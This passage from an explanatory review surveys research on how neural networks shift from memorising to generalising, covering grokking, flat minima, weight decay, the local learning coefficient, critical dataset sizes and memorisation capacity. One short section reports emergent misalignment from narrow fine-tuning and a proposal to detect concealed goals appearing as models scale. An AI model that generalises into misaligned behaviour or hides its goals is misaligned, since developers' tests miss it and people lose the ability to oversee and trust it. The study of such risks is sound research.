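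Basin membership predicted the HANS scores much better than how steeply the loss rose around each solution did. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes dividing the models by basin as essentially equivalent to dividing them by HANS score. Juneja and colleagues are more cautious. They found a continuous relationship, in which models nearer the boundary between the basins behaved more like those on the other side. The two groups' MNLI scores also differed, though much less than their HANS scores did, so the copies did not perform quite identically on in-distribution data.

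The ranking of the basins also depended on the diagnostic test, and it reversed on one set of HANS examples. These include sentences like "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which doesn't imply that the artist slept. A model gets these wrong if it assumes that every complete clause in a sentence is true. Models that did well on these examples tended to be in the basin whose members relied on word overlap.

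Longer training didn't always move a model to the other basin. In the paraphrase experiments, some word-overlap models near the boundary drifted towards the other group, while those further away became more firmly established in their own. This differs from grokking, and early measurements could therefore be used to predict which rule a model will end up using, but not when a jump would happen.

Small networks trained from scratch show similar variation. McCoy and colleagues report that Weber and colleagues trained 50 networks to replace symbols. All scored above 99% on new examples of the same kind, but their scores on one out-of-distribution test ranged from close to zero to over 90%. Results also varied with the random seed for Zhao and colleagues' transformers, which were trained to turn statements into questions. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) argues that the training data drive the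 learning of grammatical rules like the one in that task, and that the outcome can be unstable.

### Generalisation that nobody wanted

A model can also generalise from its training in ways its developers did not want. In emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, fine-tuning on a narrow task produces misaligned behaviour across a broad range of other situations. A test set drawn from the narrow task would not reveal this, because the model could do exactly what the fine-tuning examples asked and still respond badly to unrelated questions.

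Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that this kind of ambiguity is a general problem for AI alignment. Most alignment methods change the training data, but several solutions may perform equally well on that data and behave differently elsewhere. They conclude that testing a model's behaviour is not enough, and that researchers need to understand how data shape its internal structure. The BERT experiments support their premise, although better tests did expose the difference there.

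To find out whether emergent misalignment develops abruptly, researchers would need to test the model at many closely spaced checkpoints during fine-tuning, using questions unrelated to the fine-tuning task. They would also need to score the answers on a continuous scale, as well as label each one aligned or misaligned.

AISI proposes looking for sharp transitions while models are fine-tuned with scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't reliably judge. It says it knows of no earlier work on this question, or on whether signs of concealed goals would suddenly increase at a particular model size and whether scaling laws could forecast that size.

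### What a predictor has to name

The composition experiments show that a warning signal can be accurate for one test and misleading for another. One candidate signal is the appearance of the bridge entity inside the network, which might suggest that the network will soon be able to answer two-step questions. In Ye and colleagues' network, the correct bridge was directly readable from an intermediate state for 92% of practised facts while the network was still memorising. For isolated facts, the figure rose from 68% in that phase to almost 100% by the time the network could use them in the first step of a question.

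The signal would come early for practised facts and would be at least loosely related to success when the first step uses an isolated fact. When the second step uses an isolated fact, the signal would wrongly predict success, because the network never learned to answer those questions. Kohli and colleagues saw the same problem in their ordinary eight-layer transformer, which found the bridge for isolated facts but could not complete the second step.

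A prediction therefore has to specify, before the run begins, the test set, which parts of it are new and in what role, and the score that counts as success. It must also allow for the possibility that the network never generalises. In Wang and colleagues' main composition run, a forecast of generalisation at around 700,000 steps would have been about right for new combinations of practised facts but wrong for combinations of isolated facts, to which the model had not generalised even after 2 million steps.

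## Why would training leave a memorising solution for a generalising one?

Wang and colleagues' composition network kept changing long after it had finished memorising. Training only lowers the loss on the training examples, plus a penalty on large weights if weight decay is used. A network that already fits those examples has little training loss left to remove, so it isn't obvious why it should keep changing, let alone start to generalise. The usual explanations concern the loss landscape, which is the loss as a function of all the weights, like height as a function of position on a map. Most of the evidence comes from small networks on artificial tasks.

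### Flat solutions and the trouble with measuring flatness

A network with more weights than it needs can fit the same data in many ways. In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed that the solutions that generalise are the flat ones, which lie in a large connected region of weight settings with about the same error. Because small changes to the weights do little harm in a flat solution, the weights can be written with fewer digits and so contain less information about the particular training examples. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) adds a geometric reason. In a sharp solution, the boundaries between classes pass close to training examples, so a slight change in the weights misclassifies some of them.

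Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that flatness depends on which weights are used to express a function. The simplest case is a network with one input, one hidden unit and two weights, u into the hidden unit and v out of it. The hidden unit is a rectifier, which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If the network has to output 1 when the input is 1, its squared error for positive u is (uv − 1)², so u = 1, v = 1 and u = 10, v = 0.1 both fit perfectly. They also give the same output for every other input, because the smaller v cancels the larger u. Yet the loss's largest curvature at these points is 2(u² + v²), which is 4 for the first setting and about 200 for the second.

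Dinh and colleagues prove that multiplying one layer's weights by a number and dividing the next layer's by it can make almost any solution of a rectifier network arbitrarily sharp. Measuring flatness by the volume of the whole low-loss region doesn't help, because these rescalings make that volume infinite, so every solution counts as infinitely flat.

The objection leaves open whether the solutions that training finds tend to be flat when they generalise. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* accepts the objection but reports that more careful measures of flatness correlate well with generalisation. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), however, reports that networks trained on synthetic tasks can be sharp or flat and still generalise perfectly. Flatness may often accompany generalisation, but using it to explain generalisation would require a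 definition of flatness that doesn't depend on how the function is parametrised.

### Shrinking the weights

The weight norm has the same defect as curvature, since it is 1.4 for the first setting above and 10 for the second. But weight decay acts directly on the norm, so the norm can affect which weights training reaches even though it doesn't determine what the network computes.

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) explain grokking in terms of the norm of a network's weights. They trained networks at many fixed norms, rescaling the weights after every step, and recorded the final losses. Plotted against the norm, the training loss is L-shaped, high for small weights and close to zero for all larger ones. The test loss is U-shaped and lowest at an intermediate norm, w_c. Above w_c, a network can therefore fit its training data perfectly and still fail on new data.

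A network that starts with large weights quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training set. The gradient of the training loss then almost vanishes, and only weight decay still moves the weights. If it shrinks them at a rate γ, the norm falls as w₀e^(−γt) and reaches w_c after

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c)/γ.

Halving the weight decay doubles the delay, and without weight decay the network stays where it is.

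Liu and colleagues first tested this on a small network that learned to imitate another from 100 examples. When its initial weights were twice the standard size, it failed to generalise without weight decay, generalised slowly with a little and faster with more. With half-size weights, it always generalised quickly. For the large initial weights, the time to 95% training accuracy didn't depend on weight decay, while the time to 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to it. (An output counted as correct if its error was below 0.01, so these accuracies are threshold metrics.)

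Liu and colleagues also produced grokking on more ordinary data by using large initial weights and small training sets. With 1,000 of the 60,000 training images from a set of handwritten digits, test accuracy improved long after the network had fitted the training images. With 1,000 film reviews, the network fitted its training set within 100 steps and began to generalise after about 1,000 steps, but test accuracy rose less sharply. They also removed grokking from its original setting. When they started a one-layer transformer with smaller weights and held its norm constant, training and test accuracy on addition modulo 113 rose almost together. This is the strongest evidence for their account, because they changed the norm deliberately and the delay nearly disappeared.

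The formula nevertheless underestimates the delay for that task. In Nanda and colleagues' set-up, weight decay alone would shrink the weights tenfold in about 2,300 steps, but test loss dropped about 8,000 steps after memorisation ended.

Liu and colleagues' explanation has a second, slower stage that could fill the gap. They studied a toy network for ordinary addition and varied how messy its representation of the numbers was, from random vectors to points in order along a line. Messiness hardly affected the training loss but greatly affected the test loss. However, a messy representation needs larger weights to fit the same examples. Once weight decay has shrunk the weights so far that the fit would start to suffer, they can shrink further only if the representation becomes tidier. The network then creeps along the edge of the low-loss region until it reaches the generalising solution.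 In a simplified geometry, the total time is

t = (L + h·tan θ)/(ηγ),

where η is the learning rate, L is the distance to cover in the logarithm of the norm, h is the reduction in messiness, and θ is the angle between the edge and the direction in which weight decay pushes. When the angle is close to 90 degrees, weight decay pushes almost straight into the edge and progress along it is very slow. The time is still inversely proportional to weight decay, and Liu and colleagues found roughly this relation on modular addition when they varied weight decay over about two orders of magnitude.

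Shrinking weights can't be the only reason a network leaves a memorising solution. Liu and colleagues' network for predicting a property of molecules grokked without weight decay, which they attribute to some implicit pressure in the training procedure. Prieto and colleagues' network grokked while its norm rose substantially. Liu and colleagues describe the U shape as common in practice but don't claim that it must always occur.

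### A measure that ignores how the function is written

A better measure of simplicity would give the same value to u = 1, v = 1 and u = 10, v = 0.1. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, provides one. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to individual solutions of a neural network. Take a small region around a solution, and let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings in that region whose loss is less than ε above the solution's own. As ε shrinks towards zero,

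V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. The constant c doesn't depend on ε, and m is a positive whole number. When m = 1, the logarithm disappears, and each halving of ε divides the volume by 2^λ. Specifying a setting that is good enough then takes λ more bits, so a lower λ means a simpler solution.

Lau and colleagues illustrate this with two landscapes over two weights. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², a round bowl, λ is 1 and halving ε halves the volume. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, λ is 1/4 and halving ε removes only 16% of the volume. For a bowl in d dimensions λ is d/2, so classical statistics can use the number of parameters to measure complexity. A neural network's loss is usually almost flat in some directions, so λ can be much lower than d/2.

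In the two-weight network, the perfect solutions lie on the curve uv = 1. The loss is zero along the curve and rises quadratically away from it. The low-loss settings near any solution therefore form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is 1/2 at both settings. Their difference in curvature affects only the constant c. Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. V(ε) covers only a limited region, so the infinite volumes don't arise either. The size of that region has to be chosen, as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes, and the λ of a larger region is the lowest λ among the solutions inside it.

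### Which solution is preferred, and when training moves

Bayesian statistics connects this volume to a preference between solutions. It gives each weight setting a probability proportional to e^(−nL), multiplied by a prior, where L is the average training loss and n is the number of training examples. The free energy F of a region is the negative logarithm of the region's total, so low free energy means high probability. Most of the total comes from settings within about 1/n of the lowest loss, because e^(−nL) falls off quickly beyond that. Their volume is about c·n^(−λ), which gives

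F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is now the loss at the solution itself.

Suppose that two basins both fit the 3,831 training pairs for addition modulo 113 equally well, and that λ is 200 for the memorising one and 50 for the generalising one. (The two values of λ are invented.) Their free energies differ by

(200 − 50) × log 3,831 ≈ 1,238 nats.

The generalising basin is therefore more probable by a factor of about 10⁵³⁷. To be equally probable, the memorising basin would need an average loss 0.32 lower, which is impossible if both losses are already close to zero.

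But n is the number of training examples, which doesn't change during training. The preference for the generalising solution is therefore as strong at the first epoch as at the ten-thousandth, yet a network may still take thousands of steps to reach that solution. Singular learning theory ranks the basins but doesn't predict when a network will move between them. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) treats the ranking and the timing as separate questions and doesn't claim to derive the timing.

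It is also unclear why ordinary training would follow the Bayesian probabilities. The standard argument is that training on small random batches makes the gradient noisy, and that this noise spreads the network over weight settings roughly as Bayesian statistics would. In Cullen and colleagues' version, the strength of the noise is η(n − B)/(2nB), where η is the learning rate, B is the batch size and n is the number of training examples. Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set in every batch, which makes this noise zero. Their networks still grokked, so batch noise can't have caused the change from memorisation to generalisation in those experiments.

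A low λ on a fixed training set also doesn't guarantee good performance on new examples. Watanabe showed that the expected error on new examples is about λ/n when one averages predictions over the Bayesian distribution, but this result assumes a solution that is correct for all possible examples, which a memorising one isn't. With λ = 200 and n = 3,831, the formula gives about 0.05 nats, far less than the test loss of a network that has only memorised. One can still compare the volumes around two solutions on the training set, as Cullen and colleagues do.

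### How researchers estimate the coefficient

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a space with thousands or millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead perturb the trained weights and see how much the loss rises. A sampling program starts at the solution w* and takes many small steps, moving down the loss gradient while adding random noise and pulling the weights back towards w*. The estimate is

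λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled networks − loss at w*),

with β = 1/log n. For 3,831 examples, nβ is about 464, so an average rise of 0.1 in the loss gives an estimate of 46.

The method can work on large models. Lau and colleagues found it accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the exact value is known from theory. In a standard image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower estimates of the coefficient and higher test accuracy, even though most of the training losses had fallen to zero. Other researchers have tracked the coefficient while training small language models.

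But deep linear networks are an easier case than a network in the middle of grokking. The theory assumes that w* is a minimum, whereas a checkpoint may still be on a slope. The sampler can then find weights with lower loss than the checkpoint, which can even make the estimate negative. Cullen and colleagues describe further problems with the sampler's settings. It becomes unstable if its steps are too large, and if they are too small it hardly moves and the estimate is close to zero. It may also move into another basin if β is too low.

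When Cullen and colleagues varied only the step size and the strength of the pull towards w*, their estimates for the same trained model differed by orders of magnitude. They set nβ to 30 for most of their experiments, so an estimate of 340 would require the sampled networks to have an average loss about 11 higher than the trained network's. A network that always outputs zeros has a squared error of at most 1 on their task, so networks with such a high average loss could hardly count as neighbours of a good solution. Cullen and colleagues therefore keep the settings fixed and interpret only the relative sizes of their estimates.

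### A formula and a hundred runs

Cullen and colleagues derived λ for a two-layer network without attention whose hidden units square their inputs, trained on addition modulo p. Each hidden unit has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing ones. Multiplying the incoming weights by α and dividing the outgoing ones by α² changes nothing, so 3p − 1 directions per unit make a difference. With K hidden units, the formula for a typical generalising solution is

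λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

For p = 23 and K = 10, the formula gives λ = 340. If the solution effectively uses only five distinct units, λ is 170. Half the total number of weights is 345, so unless some units are redundant, λ is below that only because of the rescalings.

For the memorising solution, they assumed that training changes only the output weights, not the hidden units. They put λ between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, provided that K is larger than 2p − 1 and much smaller than p². For their main experiment, with p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formulas give at most about 27,000 for memorising and 81,000 for generalising, whereas their account needs the generalising value to be lower. The order reverses only if the generalising solution uses fewer than about a third of its hidden units. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the memorising calculation ignores every direction in which the hidden units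 could change. Even so, the formulas don't establish that the generalising solution is simpler.

Cullen and colleagues found that the estimated LLC after training increased in proportion to the number of hidden units. They take this as evidence that wider networks aren't simply the small network's solution plus redundant units. This makes it harder to argue that the generalising solution has a low λ because it needs only a few units, but it doesn't settle the question.

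The LLC curves during training fit their account better. They trained the main network with 100 seeds and estimated λ at checkpoints using only the training data. On average, the estimate rose to a peak and then fell while validation accuracy climbed and training accuracy barely changed. They found similar curves for other values of p, widths and training settings. Larger learning rates gave lower peaks and less severe grokking, with severity measured as the average gap between training and validation accuracy over a run.

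The total curvature of the loss followed the LLC closely until the network had generalised, so it would have served about as well as the LLC during the transition. Afterwards, the LLC kept falling to a plateau while the curvature rose, so the network became sharper and, as measured by the LLC, simpler at the same time.

These curves show that estimated complexity falls as the network generalises, but they don't show that the network moved from one basin to another. A move between two separate basins would suggest a quick step in λ from one level to another, but the published curve averages 100 seeds, which would hide such steps if they came at different times. The correlation also doesn't show that low complexity caused the network to generalise, since weight decay or feature learning could have lowered both λ and the test loss.

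### Grokking as a first-order transition

In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) study networks trained with random noise until they reach equilibrium. They calculate how that equilibrium changes with the amount of data, the noise or the network's width, rather than with training time. They compare a first-order transition to the compression of water vapour, in which droplets form and coexist with the vapour until all of it is liquid.

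The droplets in their theory are neurons. In one of their two models, a small network learns a function that depends only on the input's position along a single direction, through a linear term and a cubic term. Before the transition, the neurons' weights have no particular alignment with that direction. In the mixed phase, some neurons are aligned with it and the others are unchanged. Eventually all of them align.

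To check this, Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks, the smallest with 700 hidden units and 3,000 training examples. As they lowered the noise, the networks started to learn the cubic part at a level of about 0.18, and the change became sharper when they scaled up the whole system. They estimated that a model with fixed features would need about 500,000 examples to learn that part.

Their second model is a network with squared units that learns modular addition. For modulus 401, the calculated mixed phase runs from a noise level of 0.227 down to 0.175, and over that range the network's error falls by only about 30%. A first-order transition can therefore be abrupt for each neuron but gradual for the network. This might explain why Bi and colleagues found statistical signs of a first-order transition even though their runs did not split into two groups, because the two states could coexist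 inside every network. However, they studied transformers, and nobody seems to have checked whether the two states coexist in those.

The theory of Rubin and colleagues explains why useful features should appear suddenly as conditions change, which is only part of grokking. It has less to do with memorisation than the paper's title suggests. The modular addition calculation uses every possible pair as training data, so there is no test set. They acknowledge that their approximation removes the gap between training and test performance, although they report the same feature learning in networks with limited data, where a gap appears.

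### Crossing a barrier or drifting along a valley

The word "basin" suggests a wall between the memorising and generalising solutions. If there is one, the network has to wait for a rare run of random pushes to carry it over. Chemists describe such waits with Eyring's formula, in which the rate of crossing is proportional to

e^(−(F₁ − F₀)/T),

where F₀ is the free energy of the starting region, F₁ that of the pass between the two regions, and T the temperature, or strength of the noise. The chance of crossing is the same at every step, however long the network has already waited. With an average wait of 10,000 steps, a tenth of runs would cross within about 1,050 steps and another tenth would still be waiting after 23,000.

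In Omnigrok, by contrast, the network drifts along a connected valley, with weight decay pushing it in a consistent direction. The two pictures predict different kinds of sharpness:

| Observation | Crossing a barrier | Drifting along a valley |
|---|---|---|
| Change inside the network before test performance improves | Little or none | Steady |
| Onset in different seeds | Widely scattered | Similar, if they start in similar places |
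| Remaining wait, later in the plateau | As long as before | Shorter |
| Rise in test accuracy within a run | Abrupt | Abrupt or gradual |

A drift can still produce an abrupt test curve, as it did in Barak and colleagues' simplified parity network.

*How to explain grokking* (Kozyrev, 2025) combines the two explanations. In a network with many spare weights, the perfect solutions form one connected set, so the network can move between them without its loss rising. It moves through this set at random, and the barrier is entropic: the way through is narrow, so random steps rarely find it. If each additional training example removes the same proportion of the set, the starting region shrinks exponentially as data are added, and so does the time to leave it. This agrees with the steep effect of data that Power and colleagues measured.

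Kozyrev also argues that a random walk takes n² steps to cover the distance that a direct route covers in n. That would explain why Power and colleagues' best-known network took about 1,000 steps to memorise and a million to generalise, although they had chosen that run as an extreme case. Nanda and colleagues' network finished memorising after about 1,400 epochs, so the same rule predicts generalisation at around two million epochs, but it came at around 10,000. That network was also trained without batch noise, so it had no obvious source of random steps. Kozyrev offers no experiments to support the argument.

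Most of the evidence from small networks favours gradual drift over a wait for a rare event. Nanda and colleagues saw steady internal change throughout the plateau. Chen and colleagues' 30 runs, which had very strong weight decay, all generalised within 12 epochs of one another, far closer together than we would expect if generalisation depended on a rare event. Liu and colleagues found that some seeds consistently took longer than others across different weight decay settings, which suggests that a network's starting point matters more than chance during training. The main exception may be Zhao and colleagues' addition networks, which had no weight decay to drive the drift and only some of which generalised. The ones that failed could have been stuck behind barriers, or they could have needed more time.

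Rubin and colleagues' theory makes it harder to tell a barrier from a drift, because each neuron could have its own barrier. If hundreds of neurons crossed at random and mostly independently, the network would change smoothly and at much the same time in every seed, as it would in a drift. To distinguish the two, one could follow individual neurons through closely spaced checkpoints and see whether each aligns with the task abruptly or gradually. One could also copy a network partway through its plateau and continue training each copy with different random noise. If the whole network has a barrier to cross, the time the copies take to generalise should vary as much as it does across fresh runs. If the network is drifting, the copies should generalise at nearly the same time, and copies made later should take less time to do so.

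## How much data does a network need before it generalises?

A network generalises only if training favours a generalising solution over a memorising one, and that depends on how many examples the network has to fit. Nanda and colleagues' network learned to add from about 3,800 pairs. With only 50 pairs, it could have memorised them using very small weights, and weight decay would have done little to push it away from that solution. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that there is a critical dataset size between these extremes, at which memorising and generalising need equally large weights.

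### Why the costs cross

Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small weight norm. Training with weight decay minimises

average training loss + ½αP²,

where P is the weight norm and α is the strength of the weight decay. Once a network gets every training example right, larger logits still reduce the loss, but they need larger weights, which increase the penalty. If two circuits can both answer the training examples, the network can lower the total by relying more on the efficient one.

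The amount of training data affects a circuit's efficiency by changing how large its weights must be. When an example is added to the training set of a fully trained network, the weights have to grow only if the network gets that example wrong. A generalising circuit gets new examples right, so its norm doesn't depend on the size of the training set, but a memorising circuit almost always gets them wrong, so its norm rises as the training set grows.

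A simplified calculation shows where the costs cross. Suppose that every memorised example adds the same amount c to the squared norm, and that the generalising circuit has a squared norm of G however many examples there are. With D examples, the penalty is ½αcD for memorising and ½αG for generalising. These are equal when

D = G/c.

The weight decay strength α cancels out, so stronger weight decay may make a network generalise sooner but shouldn't change how much data it needs. For some tasks, the critical size may exceed the number of examples that exist. That is one possible reason Power and colleagues' network never learned x³ + xy² + y, even when trained on 95% of the table.

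Efficiency explains which solution a network ends up with. To explain why generalisation comes late, Varma and colleagues also assume that networks learn the generalising circuit more slowly. They illustrated this with a simulation of two lookup tables, one correct everywhere and the other correct only on the training examples, whose outputs training could strengthen or weaken. When the fully correct table was more efficient but slower to learn, the simulation grokked. When they made it less efficient than the other table, test loss stayed high. When training strengthened both tables at the same speed, test loss fell together with training loss. The simulation shows that these conditions are enough to produce grokking, but it isn't evidence that real networks meet them, because Varma and colleagues built them in.

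### Losing the ability to generalise

They therefore tested four predictions on one-layer transformers, mainly on addition modulo 113. The most direct was that memorising networks would need a larger norm to produce the same logit when they had more examples to fit, and that generalising networks would not. They trained on random answers to get networks that could only memorise. For networks that relied on the addition circuit, they used large training sets and checked that over 95% of the output came from waves of the kind the circuit uses. The results matched the prediction, but the norms varied a lot between seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than some of the generalising ones.

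Two more predictions concern a network that has already generalised and then continues training on too little data. Memorising is then the more efficient solution, so the network should lose its ability to generalise, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs and then continued with a small subset. With the smallest subsets, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to almost zero, although the networks had earlier answered them correctly. The subset contained nothing new, so this differs from the forgetting that often occurs when networks train on new tasks. The final accuracy hardly depended on the strength of weight decay, which was the second prediction. Varma and colleagues also found ungrokking on other arithmetic and permutation tasks, and in most cases the final accuracy was again independent of weight decay.

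They describe the boundary as sharp, and it is narrow compared with the full table, but it looks gradual compared with the dataset sizes at which it occurs. In a more closely spaced series, they used seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 pairs, each about 25% larger than the last, with ten seeds at each size. Final accuracy changed smoothly with the amount of data, and some networks ended with intermediate accuracy.

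The remaining, more tentative prediction was that a network trained near the critical size could end up either with one dominant circuit or with a mixture that generalises only partly. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch, with ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 pairs. At least six ended with partial generalisation, which the researchers call semi-grokking, and one of these had a test accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at a middling level for millions of epochs before generalising fully. A network trained on 1,532 pairs reached 55% after 8 million epochs, remained there for another 10 million and then rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the semi-grokked networks would also have generalised fully with more training, so partial generalisation may be a long but temporary stage.

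The theory predicted that a boundary exists and that weight decay wouldn't move it, but Varma and colleagues had to estimate its position from experiments. The position depends on where training starts. A network trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 pairs, whereas networks that had already generalised fell to that level only with 800 to 1,000. Physicists call this dependence on history hysteresis and often see it at first-order transitions, but unfinished training could produce the same gap. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification.

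Their explanation also relies on weight decay, although Power and colleagues' best-known network grokked without it. They suggest that gradient descent also tends towards efficient circuits, so the change could still happen without weight decay, but more slowly.

### A formula for modular addition

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, calculates how the amount of data needed depends on the task. The theory covers a two-layer network, without attention, learning modular addition and similar operations.

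For each hidden neuron, Tian defines an energy that measures how closely the neuron's output is related to the correct answers in the training set. Once the output layer has fitted the training data using random features, training starts to change each neuron's weights in a way that increases its energy, until the energy reaches a peak. If the training set contains all M² pairs and M is odd, every peak for addition modulo M corresponds to a single-frequency wave, like those in Nanda and colleagues' network. With these features, 252 neurons can give every answer correctly for M = 127, whereas a network that used one neuron to memorise each pair would need 16,129.

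With fewer pairs, the energy landscape changes and the peaks may disappear. Tian proves that they survive with probability at least 1 − δ if the training set contains, up to a constant factor,

M log(M/δ)

randomly chosen pairs. For M = 127, M log M is about 615, or 4% of all possible pairs. Setting δ to 0.05 raises the figure to about 1,000. Because of the unknown constant, neither number is a forecast of how many pairs a real network needs. The useful part of the result is the rate of growth. Doubling M quadruples the number of possible pairs but only slightly more than doubles the amount of data required, so the network can learn from a smaller share of a larger table.

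Roughly, the logarithm comes from the need to see every number in both input positions. Tian's network has separate weights for each number in each position, so it can't learn how to handle a number in a position where it never appears. If pairs arrive at random, it takes about M log M of them for every number to appear at least once in a given position. The proof itself concerns the stability of the peaks, and it makes the simplifying assumptions that the hidden neurons square their inputs, learn independently of one another and have weights of a fixed overall size. The theorem gives a sufficient amount of data, which may be more than the minimum.

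Tian compared the formula with networks of 2,048 hidden neurons, averaging over 20 seeds. As M grew, the share of pairs needed for generalisation fell roughly in proportion to (log M)/M, for both prime and composite moduli. The theory predicts this scaling but not the constant of proportionality. Test accuracy rose from 0 to 1 around the boundary, but because the results are averaged over seeds, the width of the boundary for a single network is uncertain.

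The learning rate can also determine whether a network generalises near the boundary, although it doesn't appear in the formula. With M = 127 and 3,225 training pairs, about five times M log M, networks generalised at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but memorised at 0.005. Tian explains that generalising and memorising peaks both exist at this dataset size, and that small steps keep the network near a generalising peak while large ones take it to a memorising peak with higher energy.

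The missing constant may also differ greatly between tasks. For operations where the order of the inputs matters, the formula has an extra factor of d², where d is the dimension of the feature the network must learn. A network needs features with d of at least 4 to tell all 120 permutations of five objects apart, so the formula gives 16 × 120 × log 120, or about 9,200 pairs, which is 64% of the table. But Power and colleagues' transformer learned this task from 25 to 30% of the table. The boundary therefore seems to lie well above the formula's scale for modular addition and well below it for permutations, although the two networks also had different architectures.

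The variety of the data matters as well as the amount. Tian considers a training set in which every pair has the same answer, such as 3 + 4 and 2 + 5. All the peaks are then memorising ones, however many pairs the set contains. Variety matters in a similar way for in-context learning. A model trained on only a few tasks can learn to recognise which of them a prompt belongs to, but with many tasks a general method becomes more useful. Tian notes that the theory is consistent with work by Nguyen and Reddy (2025) showing that task diversity is important for generalisation.

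### When a language model runs out of room

A network might also stop memorising because it has reached its capacity. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this capacity in small language models. They define memorisation as the number of bits the trained model saves in storing a text, beyond those already saved by a reference model of the same kind of data. To find a model's capacity, they trained it on random sequences of tokens, which offer nothing to generalise. The amount memorised rose with the size of the training set, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Individual models trained with 16-bit numbers ranged from 2.9 to 3.9. Using 32-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8.

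Their model with 6.86 million parameters had a capacity of about 25.1 million bits, or 3.1 megabytes. Each random sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence carried 704. The model could therefore memorise about 35,700 sequences. Ordinary text is more predictable. If a good reference model can encode it at 4 bits per token (an assumed figure), a 64-token passage contains 256 bits, and the model could memorise about 98,000 such passages.

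This is close to what Morris and colleagues observed when they trained models on web text. Test loss rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then began to fall once the dataset exceeded it, at around 100,000 passages depending on the number of parameters. The close match in the example depends on the assumption of 4 bits per token. But Morris and colleagues measured the capacity on random sequences and the information content of the text with a reference model, so they did not simply fit the boundary to the test losses.

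They call this the beginning of grokking, but each point on their curve comes from a separate model trained on a different amount of data, so the curve doesn't show a delay within a single training run. One theory they offer is that a model whose capacity is full has to share information between examples, which leads to generalisation.

Limited capacity can't explain the boundary in modular addition. The transformer that Varma and colleagues used has about 227,000 parameters, so it could hold about 800,000 bits at Morris and colleagues' figure of 3.6 bits per parameter. Memorising one answer between 0 and 112 takes 6.8 bits, so two thousand answers would take up less than 2% of the capacity, and the whole addition table about 11%. The comparison is rough because Morris and colleagues trained on different data. Still, the addition network evidently generalised long before it was full, which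 supports the idea that weight decay increased the penalty for memorising.

For language models, the change is gradual. Morris and colleagues tried to tell from the loss on a passage whether it had been in the training set. They scored these guesses with an F1 score, which combines missed passages and false accusations, and on which chance is 0.5 and perfect detection is 1. From smaller models, they derived a formula linking this score to a model's capacity and the amount of training data. They then used it to choose training sets for two larger models:

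| Size of training set, relative to the smallest | Predicted score | Observed, 124 million parameters | Observed, 1.56 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 4.1 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 9.1 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The training set had to grow about ninefold for individual passages to go from easily detectable to almost undetectable. The formula was least accurate in the middle of this range, but it predicted results for models it had not been fitted to.

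Some passages remain memorised well past the boundary. A model with 20 million parameters, trained on more English text than it could store, could still reproduce a whole Japanese passage from a single token of it. Most of the strongly memorised passages contained rare words or non-English text. The models trained on the most data completed ordinary training passages hardly more often than passages they had never seen, so those completions were due to generalisation.

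Large language models are far beyond this boundary. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 4 bits per token, that is about 2,000 times the model's capacity, assuming that the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, measured on models with up to 20 million parameters, still applies. However, this ratio is for the training data as a whole. Even when a model is trained on far more text than it can store, the data can still contain too few examples of a particular skill.

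In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) induced grokking in simplified language models by rescaling the initial weights and adjusting weight decay. They found that the models generalised only once the dataset reached a critical size, and that the transition was smoother on language data. Varma and colleagues suggest a possible reason. They attribute the sharp change in arithmetic to there being no circuits intermediate between the memorising and generalising ones, whereas language requires many circuits that differ in efficiency and in how fast a network learns them. Zhu and colleagues also found that larger models needed more data, as one would expect if a model has to use up its capacity to memorise before it generalises.

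### Image generators that copy or create

Memorisation is easy to see in image generation, because a model that has memorised its training images produces copies of them. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step.

Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, trained diffusion models on pictures of handwritten digits, clothes, churches and ten kinds of everyday object and animal. For each collection, they used 38 training set sizes, from two images to the full set. They generated four times as many images as each model had trained on and sorted them into three groups. Memorised images closely matched a training image. Generalised images matched neither a training image nor another generated one. What they call spurious images were not in the training set, but the model produced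 them repeatedly. One was a shirt with a single sleeve, from a model trained on shirts with two sleeves or none.

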